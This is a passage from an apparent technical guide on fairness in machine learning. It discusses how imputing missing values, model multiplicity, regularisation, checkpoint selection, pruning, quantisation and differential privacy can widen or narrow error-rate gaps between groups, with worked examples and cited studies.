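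Filling in values can create an error-rate gap even if the model treats identical records identically. Suppose the clinic's model catches 80% of ill patients whose blood test is on record. Where the test is missing, the developers fill in the average result. This makes the patient look typical, so the model always answers "healthy". If 10% of ill patients in group A and 40% in group B have no test, the miss rates are

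A: 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 20% = 28%

B: 0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 20% = 52%

The model does equally well in both groups among patients who were tested. The 24-point gap comes entirely from differences in who was tested.

Few researchers check for this. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of clinical machine learning papers in which 65% of the papers mentioned missing values, but fewer than 10% stated their assumptions about them, and only 24% examined how their handling of them affected the conclusions.

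### Why values go missing unequally

Jeanselme and colleagues describe three routes by which medical care can leave more gaps in one group's records than in another's:

- Poor access to care. People with poor insurance, or who live far from a hospital, have fewer check-ups and fewer advanced tests.
- Guidelines made for other patients. Women with heart failure may report fatigue, while men more often report chest pain. If a guideline recommends a heart scan for chest pain, fewer women with the illness will get one.
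- Tests ordered on expectation. Doctors tend to order a test when they think it will show something. General practitioners, for instance, are more likely to record the weight of patients who are underweight or overweight.

Surveys have similar problems. In *Fairness without Imputation*, Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022) examined an American study of more than 23,000 high school students and their parents. The table shows how often answers were missing.

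| Question | White and Asian students | Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students |
|---|---|---|
| Student's confidence in their own maths ability | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| Main caregiver's education | 22.8% | 29.8% |
| Second caregiver's education | 35.8% | 51.0% |

The largest difference probably reflects family structure, since more children in the second group live with a single parent. Boys and girls barely differed on the same question (44.5% and 43.4%), so a developer who checked only for differences by sex would have found nothing unusual.

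People also leave questions blank on purpose. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) note in *Fairness and Missing Values* that people may withhold a fact if they expect a truthful answer to lead to discrimination.

### Three missingness mechanisms

Whether a fill is any good depends on why the value is missing. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms:

- Missing completely at random: whether a value is missing has nothing to do with any feature, as when a laboratory drops a tray of samples.
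- Missing at random: whether a value is missing depends only on facts that are on record. If doctors order a test for everyone over 60 and for few others, age explains the gaps.
- Missing not at random: whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, or on something else that nobody recorded. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, give the example of questions about alcohol, which people with a drinking problem are more likely to leave blank because of stigma.

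Poor access to care can produce gaps that are completely random within each group but more common in one of them. These values are missing at random if group membership is recorded. Values are also missing at random when guidelines determine who gets tested based on recorded symptoms. If doctors instead order tests based on the results they expect, the values are missing not at random.

Developers can test whether values are missing completely at random, for example by comparing the other features of complete and incomplete records. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ran such a test on the Adult data, the COMPAS data and a list of Titanic passengers, and rejected the assumption for all three. No test can distinguish between the other two mechanisms, because that would require knowing the missing values.

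Gaps can also be completely random within each group but not in the combined data. Jeong and colleagues prove this with two groups of equal size. In the first, 10% of people have a positive test result and 10% of results are missing. In the second, both figures are 90%. The gaps are completely random within each group, but in the combined data 18% of the recorded results are positive, compared with 82% of the missing ones. A developer who filled the gaps using the combined recorded results would greatly underestimate how many of the missing results are positive.

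The reverse can also happen. In the paper's second example, half of the recorded results and half of the missing ones are positive, so the combined data look harmless. But in one group, 75% of the recorded results and only 33% of the missing ones are positive, and in the other group the figures are swapped. Developers therefore need to consider each group separately.

### Dropping records or estimating values

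The simplest method is listwise deletion, which drops every record that has a missing value. *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) cites a review in which 81% of studies used it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that three common software toolkits for measuring fairness dropped incomplete rows or columns, and that a fourth assumed the user had already dealt with them.

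Deleting incomplete records removes a larger share of the group with more missing values. If 40% of the students in the survey belonged to the second group, dropping everyone without an answer about the second caregiver would reduce that group's share to 34%. The model would also learn little about single-parent families. And deletion works only in training, since a clinic can't drop a patient who arrives without a blood test.

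Mean imputation replaces each missing value with the feature's average, or with its most common value (the mode) if the feature is categorical. This keeps every record, but it doesn't use a record's other values to estimate the missing one.

Model-based methods use that information. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the other features, and nearest-neighbour imputation averages the values of the most similar people on record. Another widely recommended method is multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE). The version that Jeanselme and colleagues used first fills every gap with the median. It then takes each incomplete feature in turn, fits a regression that predicts it from all the others, and draws new values for the gaps from that regression. It cycles through the features repeatedly.

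"Multiple" means the developers repeat the whole process to get several completed datasets. The filled values differ between datasets, and the differences show how uncertain those values are. Jeanselme and colleagues made ten datasets, trained a model on each and averaged the predictions. MICE usually relies on the assumption that values are missing at random. If they aren't, all ten datasets can be wrong in the same direction.

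Some gaps have no true value to recover. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Impute*, give the example of income from employment for someone who has no job. Their method fills only the gaps that seem to have an ordinary value missing. It generates several possible values for each gap and treats wide variation among them as a sign that the gap should be left empty. A developer can often identify these gaps with less effort by reading the questionnaire.

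### Using the gap as information

Whether a value is missing can help predict the outcome. Suppose patients who leave the question about alcohol blank have a high risk of liver disease. If the developers fill in "two drinks a week", the model can no longer distinguish these patients from people who really drink that much.

Feng and colleagues prove how much this loss can reduce accuracy. For any number a below one third, there is a population in which every way of filling in the missing values lowers the best achievable accuracy by at least a, when differences in error rates between groups must stay within a fixed limit. More data or a more flexible model would not help. The theorem does not show how common such populations are.

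A missing-value indicator avoids the loss. The developers add a column that is 1 if the value is missing and 0 otherwise, and replace the missing value with 0. In a linear model, the feature and its indicator then contribute

w·x if the value x is on record, and b if it is missing

to the score, where training chooses both w and b. This is the same as filling the gap with b/w. If w is 0.02 and b is 2.4, the model treats an untested patient as if the result were 120. Training picks this number because it predicts the outcome well, so it need not be close to the patient's real result.

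Feng and colleagues also describe two more elaborate versions. One changes the weights of the other features when a value is missing, so that age, say, counts for more in patients without a blood test. The other clusters records by which values are missing and trains a separate model for each cluster, as long as every cluster has enough people from each group.

Decision trees can handle missing values directly. A tree classifies people through a series of questions, such as whether the blood test is above 110. In "missing incorporated in attribute", training also chooses, for each question, which branch people without the value follow. A question can also be whether the value is missing. Jeong and colleagues built such trees to minimise the sum of the error rate and a penalty for the gap between groups, then took a majority vote among them. On the COMPAS data, this was more accurate at the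 same gap in miss rates than three existing fairness methods that needed missing values to be filled in. On Adult it only matched the best of the three. In the school survey it was more accurate when they allowed a larger gap, but one of the three reached a smaller gap.

Indicators and trees of this kind learn from the habits of whoever collected the data. If doctors order a test when they suspect an illness, the absence of a test predicts good health, and the model will lower the scores of untested patients. This improves overall accuracy, but it also lowers the scores of patients in B whose illness doctors failed to suspect. Feng and colleagues also mention the risk that people may learn to hide a fact if leaving it blank gets them a better result than reporting it.

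### One average for two groups

Jeong and colleagues show how filling with a single value can serve one group worse, even under the mildest mechanism. Suppose the average blood test result is 100 in group A and 120 in group B, with a variance of 225 in each. Values are missing completely at random within each group, and 20% of the missing values belong to B. No other feature is available, so the developers have to use a single number c for every gap. Write p for a group's share of the missing values, m for its mean and v for its variance. The average squared error is

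p_A[(c − m_A)² + v_A] + p_B[(c − m_B)² + v_B]

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best fill:

c = p_A·m_A + p_B·m_B = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 120 = 104

The squared errors in the two groups are then

A: (104 − 100)² + 225 = 241

B: (104 − 120)² + 225 = 481

The fill is four times as far from B's mean as from A's because A has four times as many of the missing values. In general, c lies at a distance of p_B(m_B − m_A) from A's mean and p_A(m_B − m_A) from B's. Since the two shares add up to 1, the difference between their squares is simply p_A − p_B, which gives Theorem 1 of Jeong and colleagues:

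gap in squared error = |(p_A − p_B)(m_B − m_A)² + v_B − v_A|

Here it is 0.6 × 400 = 240. The gap can therefore come from unequal shares of the missing values, different means or different variances. If the means differ, Jeong and colleagues suggest filling in each group's missing values with that group's mean, where this is legal and ethical. That would reduce the squared error to 225 in both groups.

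Under this formula, the best fill moves towards B's mean as more of B's values go missing, because B's share of the gaps rises. But developers can average only the recorded values, and B's share of those falls, so the recorded average moves away from B's mean. Suppose A has 8,000 patients and B has 2,000. If 20% of values are missing in each group, the best fill and the recorded average are both 104. If half of B's values are missing instead, the best fill rises to 107.7 but the recorded average drops to 102.7. The squared error in B is then 524, so mean imputation gets worse for a group as its records become less complete.

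### How filling by group can backfire

Many researchers fill in each group's missing values with that group's own mean. This assumes that, within a group, people with a recorded value resemble people without one.

Suppose instead that doctors test patients in B only when they look sick. The recorded results in B average 140, but the untested patients in B would average 110 if anyone tested them. The recorded results in A average 100 and make up 80% of all results, so the pooled average is 108. If the untested patients in B have a variance of 225, the squared errors for them are

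filled with B's mean: (140 − 110)² + 225 = 1,125

filled with the pooled mean: (108 − 110)² + 225 = 229

The group's own mean makes every untested patient in B look sick, which would probably cause many false alarms.

Jeanselme and colleagues show that when a group's recorded mean is above the pooled mean, filling with the group mean does worse than filling with the pooled mean if the missing values average less than the midpoint between the two. Here the midpoint is 124, so filling by group would have been better if the untested patients had averaged 130. Nobody can calculate that average from the recorded results, so two clinics with identical recorded data could need different fills.

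They also tested the effect on predictions using simulated patients, 100,000 in a majority group and 1,000 in a minority group whose illness showed in a different feature. When half of the minority's values for that feature were missing at random, filling by group raised the minority's AUC from 0.68 to 0.87. When missingness depended on the other feature, as it might under a guideline, filling by group lowered the minority's AUC from 0.79 to 0.75. The AUC for all patients was about 0.99 in every case, so it did not reflect these differences.

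In the guideline case, filling by group restored the minority's missing values more accurately, but the predictions got worse. Other evidence suggests that accurate fills don't guarantee accurate predictions. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026) found a rank correlation of only about 0.16 to 0.32 between how well a method restored missing values and how useful the filled-in data was for prediction.

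The third simulation, in which a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself, is less convincing. Jeanselme and colleagues report that the pooled mean restored the minority's missing values far better than the minority's own mean did. But in the set-up they describe, the missing values are the high ones, which should lie closer to the minority's mean than to the pooled mean. The algebra behind the blood test example doesn't depend on this simulation.

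### Results from intensive care

Jeanselme and colleagues then used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV intensive care records. They selected 36,296 adults who had survived their first 24 hours and used up to 67 laboratory tests from that day to predict death within the following week. Doctors placed an average of 7.6 test orders on the first day for patients who later died and 5.7 for the others. Women, Black patients and publicly insured patients each averaged about half an order fewer than their comparison groups.

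The researchers filled in the missing values in several ways, trained a logistic regression each time, and assumed that the hospital could give priority to the 30% of patients with the highest scores. The table shows the miss rates, where a miss is a patient who died without receiving priority.

| Patients | Pooled mean | Group's own mean | MICE | MICE with group as a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
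| Black | 27.1% | 45.8% | 31.4% | 33.6% |
| Not Black | 36.6% | 35.0% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Publicly insured | 33.6% | 31.0% | 34.8% | 34.4% |
| Privately insured | 43.7% | 59.6% | 42.3% | 51.0% |

When missing values were filled in with the pooled mean, the model missed fewer deaths among Black patients than among others, but it missed more when group means were used. The AUC for all patients hardly differed (0.745 with the pooled mean and 0.744 with group means).

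The results for Black patients are uncertain. The miss rates have standard deviations of 7 and 8 percentage points, which implies only about 36 deaths among Black patients in the test data, so the difference between 27.1% and 45.8% amounts to about seven people. If the two rates were independent, a confidence interval for the difference would include zero. But both models were tested on the same patients, so the comparison is probably more precise than that.

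The model ranked Black patients against one another almost equally well with both methods, with an AUC of 0.807 using the pooled mean and 0.802 using the group mean. Filling by group must therefore have shifted their scores as a whole relative to other patients' scores, pushing more Black patients below the cut-off for priority. The same seems to have happened to privately insured patients, whose AUC also barely changed. A different cut-off, or separate calibration for each group, might remove much of the difference.

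Adding indicators to MICE with group as a feature raised the AUC for both men and women, but more for men, so the gap between them grew from about 0.01 to 0.02. Publicly and privately insured patients showed the same pattern. A clinic that judged the methods only by the size of the gap would reject the one with the higher AUC for both groups.

### Different fills in training and in use

A hospital that buys a model may not know how its developers filled in missing values. The developers may leave the method out of the documentation, or keep an average secret because it reveals something about the patients whose data they used. The hospital then has to choose its own replacement values, such as the average of its own patients.

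Jeong and colleagues put a limit on the harm this can do if values are missing completely at random within each group:

gap in use ≤ gap in training + K(r_A·d_A + r_B·d_B)

K is the largest possible penalty for one prediction, which is 1 if a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. The share of the group's values that are missing is r. The distance d measures how much changing the method changes the distribution of the filled records, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap between old and new. If r is 10% in group A and 40% in group B, and d is 0.5 in both, the gap in error rates could grow by up to 25 percentage points.

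Jeong and colleagues construct an example that reaches this worst case. Everyone's true label is negative, and the same feature is missing for everyone. The model predicts "positive" if that feature is at least 0.5. In training, the developers fill in 0, so the model is always right. When the model is used, somebody fills in 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so the model is wrong about everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

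The amount of missing data can also change. In tests on 36 datasets, Salvador and colleagues trained models with one share of values missing and tested them with another. Standard methods, such as filling gaps with the mean or using nearest neighbours, kept about 70% of the accuracy that complete data would have given. A network that learned to fill the gaps and classify at the same time kept 82%. Its advantage was largest when far more values were missing in the test data than in training. When the share rose only from 10% to 30%, or fell, the best standard method usually did as well or better.

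These results cover overall accuracy, not accuracy within each group. But if a new hospital tests patients in B much less often than the original hospital did, the shift will be larger for B, and the loss of accuracy will probably be larger too.

### No fill is fair for every model

Jeong and colleagues also prove that no imputation method is fair for every prediction task. They call a method suitable for a class of models if some model in that class can be both accurate and nearly equal in its errors on the filled data. They show in Theorem 3 that, for some data and some pair of model classes, no method is suitable for both classes.

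The proof is less striking than the statement. One of its two model classes contains only models that ignore the missing feature and reverse the relation between the other feature and the outcome. No fill could help such a model, so the example doesn't show two useful models that need different fills.

Experiments better support the practical conclusion. When Jeong and colleagues combined existing fairness methods with different ways of filling in missing values on the Adult dataset, one fairness method clearly did better with mean imputation, while another did slightly better with nearest-neighbour imputation.

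### Why the comparisons disagree

Published comparisons recommend different methods, partly because they ask different questions.

| Study | Gaps in the test data | Comparison between groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Yes, filled with the mean or mode | Selection rates | Filling usually gave higher accuracy than deletion, often with a larger gap |
| Jeong and colleagues | Yes | Miss rates or false alarm rates | The best fill depended on the fairness method |
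| Jeanselme and colleagues | Yes | AUC and miss rates | No method was best for every group |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Miss rates, and the average of both error-rate gaps | Indicators helped most when values were missing not at random |
| Bhatti and colleagues | No | Selection rates, miss rates and false alarm rates | Deletion gave the smallest gaps on average |
| Salvador and colleagues | Yes, in the tests described above | None | Learning to fill and classify together helped when far more was missing in use |

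The clearest disagreement is over deletion. Bhatti and colleagues took complete versions of Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, and made values missing at a rate of 50% under each of the three mechanisms. They compared deletion with three kinds of filling. Deletion gave the smallest gaps on average, and filling with the mode or nearest neighbours gave the largest.

But the study tested every model on complete records, which favours deleting incomplete ones. A model trained only on complete records is then tested on the same kind of data, whereas a model trained on filled-in data has learned partly from invented values. The result applies to clinics that will have every value for every future patient. Most clinics will be missing some, and a model trained only on complete records would then have to use filled-in values, which were absent from its training data.

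Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested on filled data, which is closer to ordinary use. But they measured only selection rates, the share of each group that gets a positive answer. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap in selection rates, so a less accurate model can easily look fairer. Groups with similar selection rates can also have very different miss rates, as they did with the clinic's first model. The study therefore can't show whether deletion or filling leads to more equal errors.

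It also reports that records with gaps are "fairer" than complete ones. In Adult, the share of high earners differed between men and women by 11 percentage points among incomplete records and by 20 among complete ones. Bhatti and colleagues object that both men and women with incomplete records may be less likely to earn a lot, which leaves less room for a difference. This is plausible, since the gaps in Adult are mostly in occupation and type of employer, and some of these people may have had no job to report. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained a decision tree that could handle gaps, keeping the incomplete records only reduced the difference in selection rates between men and women from 18.9 to 18.7 points.

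Studies also disagree about whether the mechanism behind the missing values matters. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that it doesn't significantly affect fairness, although their own results for men and women in the Adult dataset are an exception. They report that Zhang and Long (2021) found that the fairness of predictions did depend on the mechanism. Feng and colleagues found that indicators did about as well as ordinary filling when values were missing at random or completely at random, and much better when values were missing not at random.

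The test data probably explain this too. If no values are missing in the test data, the model can't use a value's absence as a clue, and the mechanism can affect only what the model learned in training. Bhatti and colleagues also didn't try indicators, so none of their models could have used the clue anyway.

In the same summary, Caton and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of an imputation method on fairness depended on the classifier used with it. They hid only 1% to 10% of values, all completely at random, and combined the results from three datasets, which may have concealed differences between them. Bhatti and colleagues found this dependence in only some of their tests. In their study, random forests had the smallest fairness gaps on average and logistic regression the largest. A ranking of imputation methods from one dataset and one classifier is therefore unreliable for a different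 dataset or classifier.

### Choosing a method and keeping it in use

Developers should begin with a table of how often each feature is missing in each group, split by outcome. Without that split, a table for the first example might have shown few missing tests in B, even though 40% of B's ill patients had no test.

For each feature with a large difference, the developers should ask the people who collect the data why values are missing. Values that are missing because a question didn't apply to someone should get their own category. For the rest, the developers should write down which mechanism they assume and what would make that assumption wrong.

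The best way to check that assumption is to obtain some of the missing values. If the clinic tested a random sample of 50 untested patients in B, their average would be accurate to within about 4 points, which is enough to tell whether untested patients are closer to 140 or to 108. Hiding some recorded values and seeing how well each method restores them requires no new tests, but it shows only how well the method works for the kind of people who get tested.

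Next, the developers should train the same model on data filled in by several methods, such as the pooled mean, the group's own mean, MICE, and a simple fill with an indicator for missing values. They should also include a tree that accepts missing values, and could try deleting incomplete records from the training data. As with resampling, they have to split the data first, then calculate every average and fit every regression on the training records alone. The test records should keep the kinds of gaps that will occur when the model is in use.

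They can then compare miss rates and false alarm rates for each group, with intervals, and look at both how well each group fares and the gap between groups. If the methods give similar results, the simplest is good enough. If the results differ, Jeanselme and colleagues' recommendation depends on how the clinic will collect data in the future. If the clinic will keep collecting data in the same way, the comparison can guide the choice of method. If it expects to collect more complete data, perhaps because using the model leads doctors to order tests, the spread of results shows how uncertain any claim about fairness is.

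The developers should release the fill as part of the model, including the averages, regressions and indicators, so that a hospital doesn't have to invent its own. If they can't publish an average for privacy reasons, they can choose a fixed number and train with it. The hospital should also track how often each value is missing in each group. If the share of B's patients without a blood test rises from 10% to 40%, the model's miss rate in B may rise sharply even though the model hasn't changed.

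## Training, selecting and thresholding the model

Two teams can start from the same completed records and still release models with different gaps between groups. The clinic's first model makes 1,140 errors in 10,000 patients. Suppose a second team trains a model on the same records, and it has the same false alarm rate of 10% in each group.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed in A | 160 (20%) | 200 (25%) |
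| Ill patients missed in B | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| False alarms | 900 | 900 |
| All errors | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| Accuracy | 88.6% | 88.6% |

A developer who selects on accuracy can't distinguish between the two models. The gap in miss rates is 20 points in the first model and 5 points in the second, where it is reversed. The second model isn't better for everyone, since it misses 40 more ill patients in A. The clinic should choose between the models deliberately, but it may not realize there is a choice to make if it compares only their accuracy.

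### Many models with the same accuracy

Once developers have fixed the target, they still choose the features, the training records, the kind of model and the random numbers from which training starts. Each choice can lead to a different model of about the same accuracy, which Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) call model multiplicity. If developers look only at accuracy, the model they pick may be arbitrarily bad on any measure of fairness.

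Improving accuracy does not necessarily make equally accurate models agree about individual people. Black and colleagues prove that models close enough in accuracy to the best possible classifier must give nearly the same answers as it does, because that classifier is generally unique, but they point out that real models are usually far from that limit. Developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, which have more variance, so two equally accurate versions may disagree about more people than two simple models would.

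*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of a gap developers can remove without losing accuracy. It starts from the best possible classifier and calculates how many expected errors changing each answer adds. If a patient's true risk is p, the change adds |2p − 1| expected errors. For a patient with a 45% risk, "healthy" is wrong 45% of the time and "ill" is wrong 55% of the time, so changing the answer from "healthy" to "ill" adds 0.1 expected errors. Developers can therefore close a gap with the fewest added errors by changing answers for people whose risk is near 50%.

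They applied this to three standard datasets, using estimated risks. Equalising the groups' rates of positive answers lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German credit records and a set of health records, and by slightly more than 2 points on the Adult dataset.

These figures show what is possible in principle, because Dai and colleagues count any list of answers as a model, including lists that no ordinary training method would produce. Their solution for positive rates also amounts to a separate threshold for each group, since it changes the weakest yes answers in one group to no and the strongest no answers in the other to yes. Choosing at random among equally accurate models did much worse. On the German data, when models could be up to 2 points less accurate than the best classifier, a model at the cutoff for the fairest 2.5% of random draws had a gap 46% smaller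 than that classifier's. Results varied by dataset.

### How long to search

American law gives companies a reason to look for such models. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a company may be liable if its decisions disadvantage a protected group and it refuses an alternative that would serve its business as well with less disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2024 paper, argues that developers can almost always find such an alternative with some effort, because many models can have the same error rate but be right about different people. Critics reply that the search could go on forever.

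*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when to stop training new models. After each model, the developers multiply the smallest gap so far by an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a smaller one. If the smallest gap is 10 points and the chance is at most 2%, one more model can be expected to reduce the gap by no more than 0.2 points. The developers stop when a reduction of that size is worth less than the cost of training another model.

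To test the rule, Hays and colleagues repeatedly drew 3,000 records from data on income, employment and mortgages, and trained 5,000 models on each draw with each of three standard methods. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Training cost about $0.00004 per model. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, so their models would probably vary less and cost more to train.

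A search can also select a model that looks fairer only by chance. If the clinic's test records include 40 ill patients from B, a miss rate of 40% has a standard error of about 8 points. If 60 models with that true rate were each tested on different patients, the best would show a miss rate of around 22%. Testing them all on the same patients reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports experiments in which some searches produced gains that held on new data and others produced no statistically significant gains. Developers therefore need to measure the chosen model's gap on a third set of records that played no part in training or selection.

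Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will return to prison within five years of release. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used data on 17,542 releases to build alternatives, including simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points. From the scoring systems within one percentage point of the best, they looked for the one with the smallest gap in error rates by age, sex and nationality. On people released in 2019, whose data they had not used in training, the largest gap was about 5 percentage points.

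The search accounts for only part of this result. Before the search, the scoring systems already had average gaps of 2.5 points in false alarms and 5.9 in misses on the 2019 releases, although their false alarm gap on the training data was 30 points. CatBoost, a method that combines decision trees, had a smaller false alarm gap than the scoring systems in training (18 points) but a larger one in 2019 (11 points), with almost the same balanced accuracy. A developer who compared gaps on the training data would have wrongly chosen CatBoost. Women made up under 4% of all releases, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

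Equally accurate models can also give different predictions for the same person. In Catalonia, two randomly chosen models from a pool of 78 made the same prediction for a person 91% of the time, and most of the differences were for people near the threshold. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports that, in a collection of face photographs, predictions were least stable for the racial group with the fewest images. Developers can reduce this instability by averaging many models. On COMPAS data, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that error rates by group varied widely between training runs with similar overall error, while the average over runs came close to equal treatment.

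### Regularisation and capacity

Regularisation penalises complexity to stop a model from fitting accidents of the sample. A common version, ridge, adds λ times the sum of the squared feature weights to the training error. Developers choose λ, and a larger value pulls the weights closer to zero.

The same λ has unequal effects because rare patterns have less data to resist it. Suppose that patients have a 10% risk of illness unless they show a warning sign, which raises it to 60%. The sign is different in each group, and appears in 400 training records from A and 100 from B. If the model starts from the 10% baseline, adds a weight for each sign and minimises squared error plus the penalty, it keeps a share n/(n + λ) of each sign's true effect, where n is the number of people who show it. With λ = 50:

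A: 10% + 50 × 400/450 = 54%

B: 10% + 50 × 100/150 = 43%

At a threshold of 50%, the model flags every patient in A who shows the sign and none in B, even though their true risks are equal. With 1,000 such records from B, the model would keep 95% of the effect and flag the patients in B who show the sign too.

This fits Blanzeisky and Cunningham's finding that strong regularisation worsened underestimation among their fictional college applicants. They also tried choosing settings to correct the problem, but in preliminary tests the underestimation score improved by only 2%.

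Weakening regularisation doesn't always help, because a very flexible model has more variance, which usually harms a small group more. Developers can plot each group's miss rate on validation records against λ. If B's miss rate is lowest at a much smaller λ than A's, the shared setting is making the model somewhat less accurate for B.

### Which checkpoint to keep

A neural network improves over many passes through the training records. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way and then choose which one to use. Suppose the clinic saves three checkpoints with equal false alarm rates.

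| Checkpoint | Miss rate in A | Miss rate in B | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 18% | 44% | 232 |
| Middle | 21% | 35% | 238 |
| Late | 33% | 33% | 330 |

Selecting for the lowest total error gives the early checkpoint. Selecting for the best result in the worst-off group gives the late one, where the higher of the two groups' miss rates is 33%. A third rule takes the lowest miss rate seen in each group, here 18% and 33%, as the ideal and selects the checkpoint closest to it, which is the middle one.

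In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared these three rules on ten medical image datasets, measuring performance by AUC. They trained ordinary networks with many settings and ranked the rules on each dataset and sensitive attribute. The rule designed to protect the worst-off group had an average rank of about 1.5 for that group's AUC, and selection on overall performance had about 2.5, a statistically significant difference. The protective rule did not significantly lower overall AUC, though it may have lowered it by an amount too small to detect. Ranks don't show how much the worst-off group's AUC improved.

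The project trained more than 7,000 models and also compared ordinary training with ten methods meant to make models fairer or more robust. None of the ten was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three main measures (overall AUC, the worst-off group's AUC and the gap). Changing the selection rule is therefore a sensible first step, and it requires no retraining if the developers have kept their checkpoints. Information about people's groups is especially useful when selecting a model, as Idrissi and colleagues also found.

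Developers should not choose a checkpoint only by minimising the gap, because one that missed 45% of ill patients in both groups would have no gap but would be worse for both groups than any of the three in the table. Zong and colleagues suggest protecting the worst-off group in diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient doesn't take anything away from another. They think gaps matter more when groups compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds.

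### Pruning and other compression

Developers often shrink a trained network so that it runs on a phone or costs less to use. Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits. Both can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while altering the answers for unusual cases.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The published relative changes imply these error rates:

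| | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9% | 1.4% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Women | 4.1% | 4.4% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Younger people | 2.6% | 2.7% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| Older people | 3.2% | 4.3% | 24.5% | 33.1% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies existing bias, emphasising that it raised the false alarm rate by 49.5% for men and only 6.3% for women. But these are relative increases from very different starting points. In percentage points, the gaps between men and women shrank slightly, from 3.2 to 3.0 for false alarms and from 43.6 to 41.1 for misses. The paper attributes the amplified bias to the shortage of blond men, but such a shortage should show up mainly as misses, and these rose by more points among women.

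The results by age are stronger evidence that pruning widens gaps in error rates. The gap between age groups grew from 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points for false alarms and from 3.1 to 4.6 points for misses. For older men, the false alarm rate roughly doubled, from 1.1% to 2.3%. So pruning widened some gaps, though not all the ones that seem to widen in the headline figures.

Later studies have found that the effect depends on how many weights developers remove and how they remove them. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) found that accuracy fell most for rare and complex classes as networks became sparser. But *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports tests suggesting that developers can remove up to 90% of a network's weights without adding bias if they prune across the whole network and then train it further.

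*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), which covers language models, summarises earlier comparisons that found pruning riskier than quantisation, both for protected groups and for trustworthiness more broadly. Hooker and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Storing weights in 8 bits changed the majority answer for about 400 images, while pruning 95% of the weights changed it for about 5,000.

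*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger quantisation made four language models favour some groups more often in the answers they generated, although measures based on the probabilities inside the models changed by less than 2%. On another test, the difference in positive outcomes between groups rose in 17 of 24 combinations of model and method, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 2. The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how this difference will change. One model's difference fell from 6.1 to 0.2 points with one 4-bit version and rose to 13.8 with an 8-bit version made by the same method.

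Developers should therefore repeat the group tests on the compressed model they intend to release. If they don't know people's groups, they can train several full and several compressed models, and look at the cases where the full models' majority answer differs from the compressed models'. In Hooker and colleagues' experiment, underrepresented attributes were unusually common in such images, and even the full models classified only about half of these images correctly.

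### Training with differential privacy

Some developers limit what a model can learn from any one person, so that nobody can work out from the model whose records it was trained on. Differential privacy makes this exact. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any possible result t, the training procedure M must satisfy

P(M(D) = t) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) = t)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1.15, one person's record can make a result at most about 3 times as likely. With ε = 4.98 the factor is about 145, and with ε = 16.2 about 11 million.

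The usual method of training a model with differential privacy limits the size of the correction that any one record can make at each step, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise. Suppose a step uses 80 patients from group A and 20 from group B, and their corrections point in opposite directions. The model already fits A fairly well, so each A patient produces a correction of 2, while each B patient produces one of 8. Both groups' corrections total 160, so they cancel out. If the limit is 4, A's total is still 160 but B's falls to 80, and the model moves further towards A. At the next step, the model fits B's patients even worse, and clipping again removes most of their influence.

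*Neither Private Nor Fair* (Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of differential privacy on networks that detect smiles, using 30,000 photographs and reducing the share of men from 30% to 0.1%. With 30% men, differential privacy added about 5 percentage points to the difference in accuracy between women and men at both ε = 16.2 and ε = 4.98. With 0.1%, or 30 photographs of men, it added 19 points at ε = 16.2 and 52 points at ε = 4.98.

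The strictest setting, ε = 1.15, often produced a smaller gap than the looser ones, but it did so by making the model worse for everyone. When 10% of the photographs showed men, overall accuracy fell from 92% without privacy to 71%. Farrand and colleagues tested a single task, and both the size of the gap and the loss of accuracy would probably differ for medical records. A clinic that needs privacy could compare each group's miss rate at several values of ε and collect more records from the small group before choosing a value.

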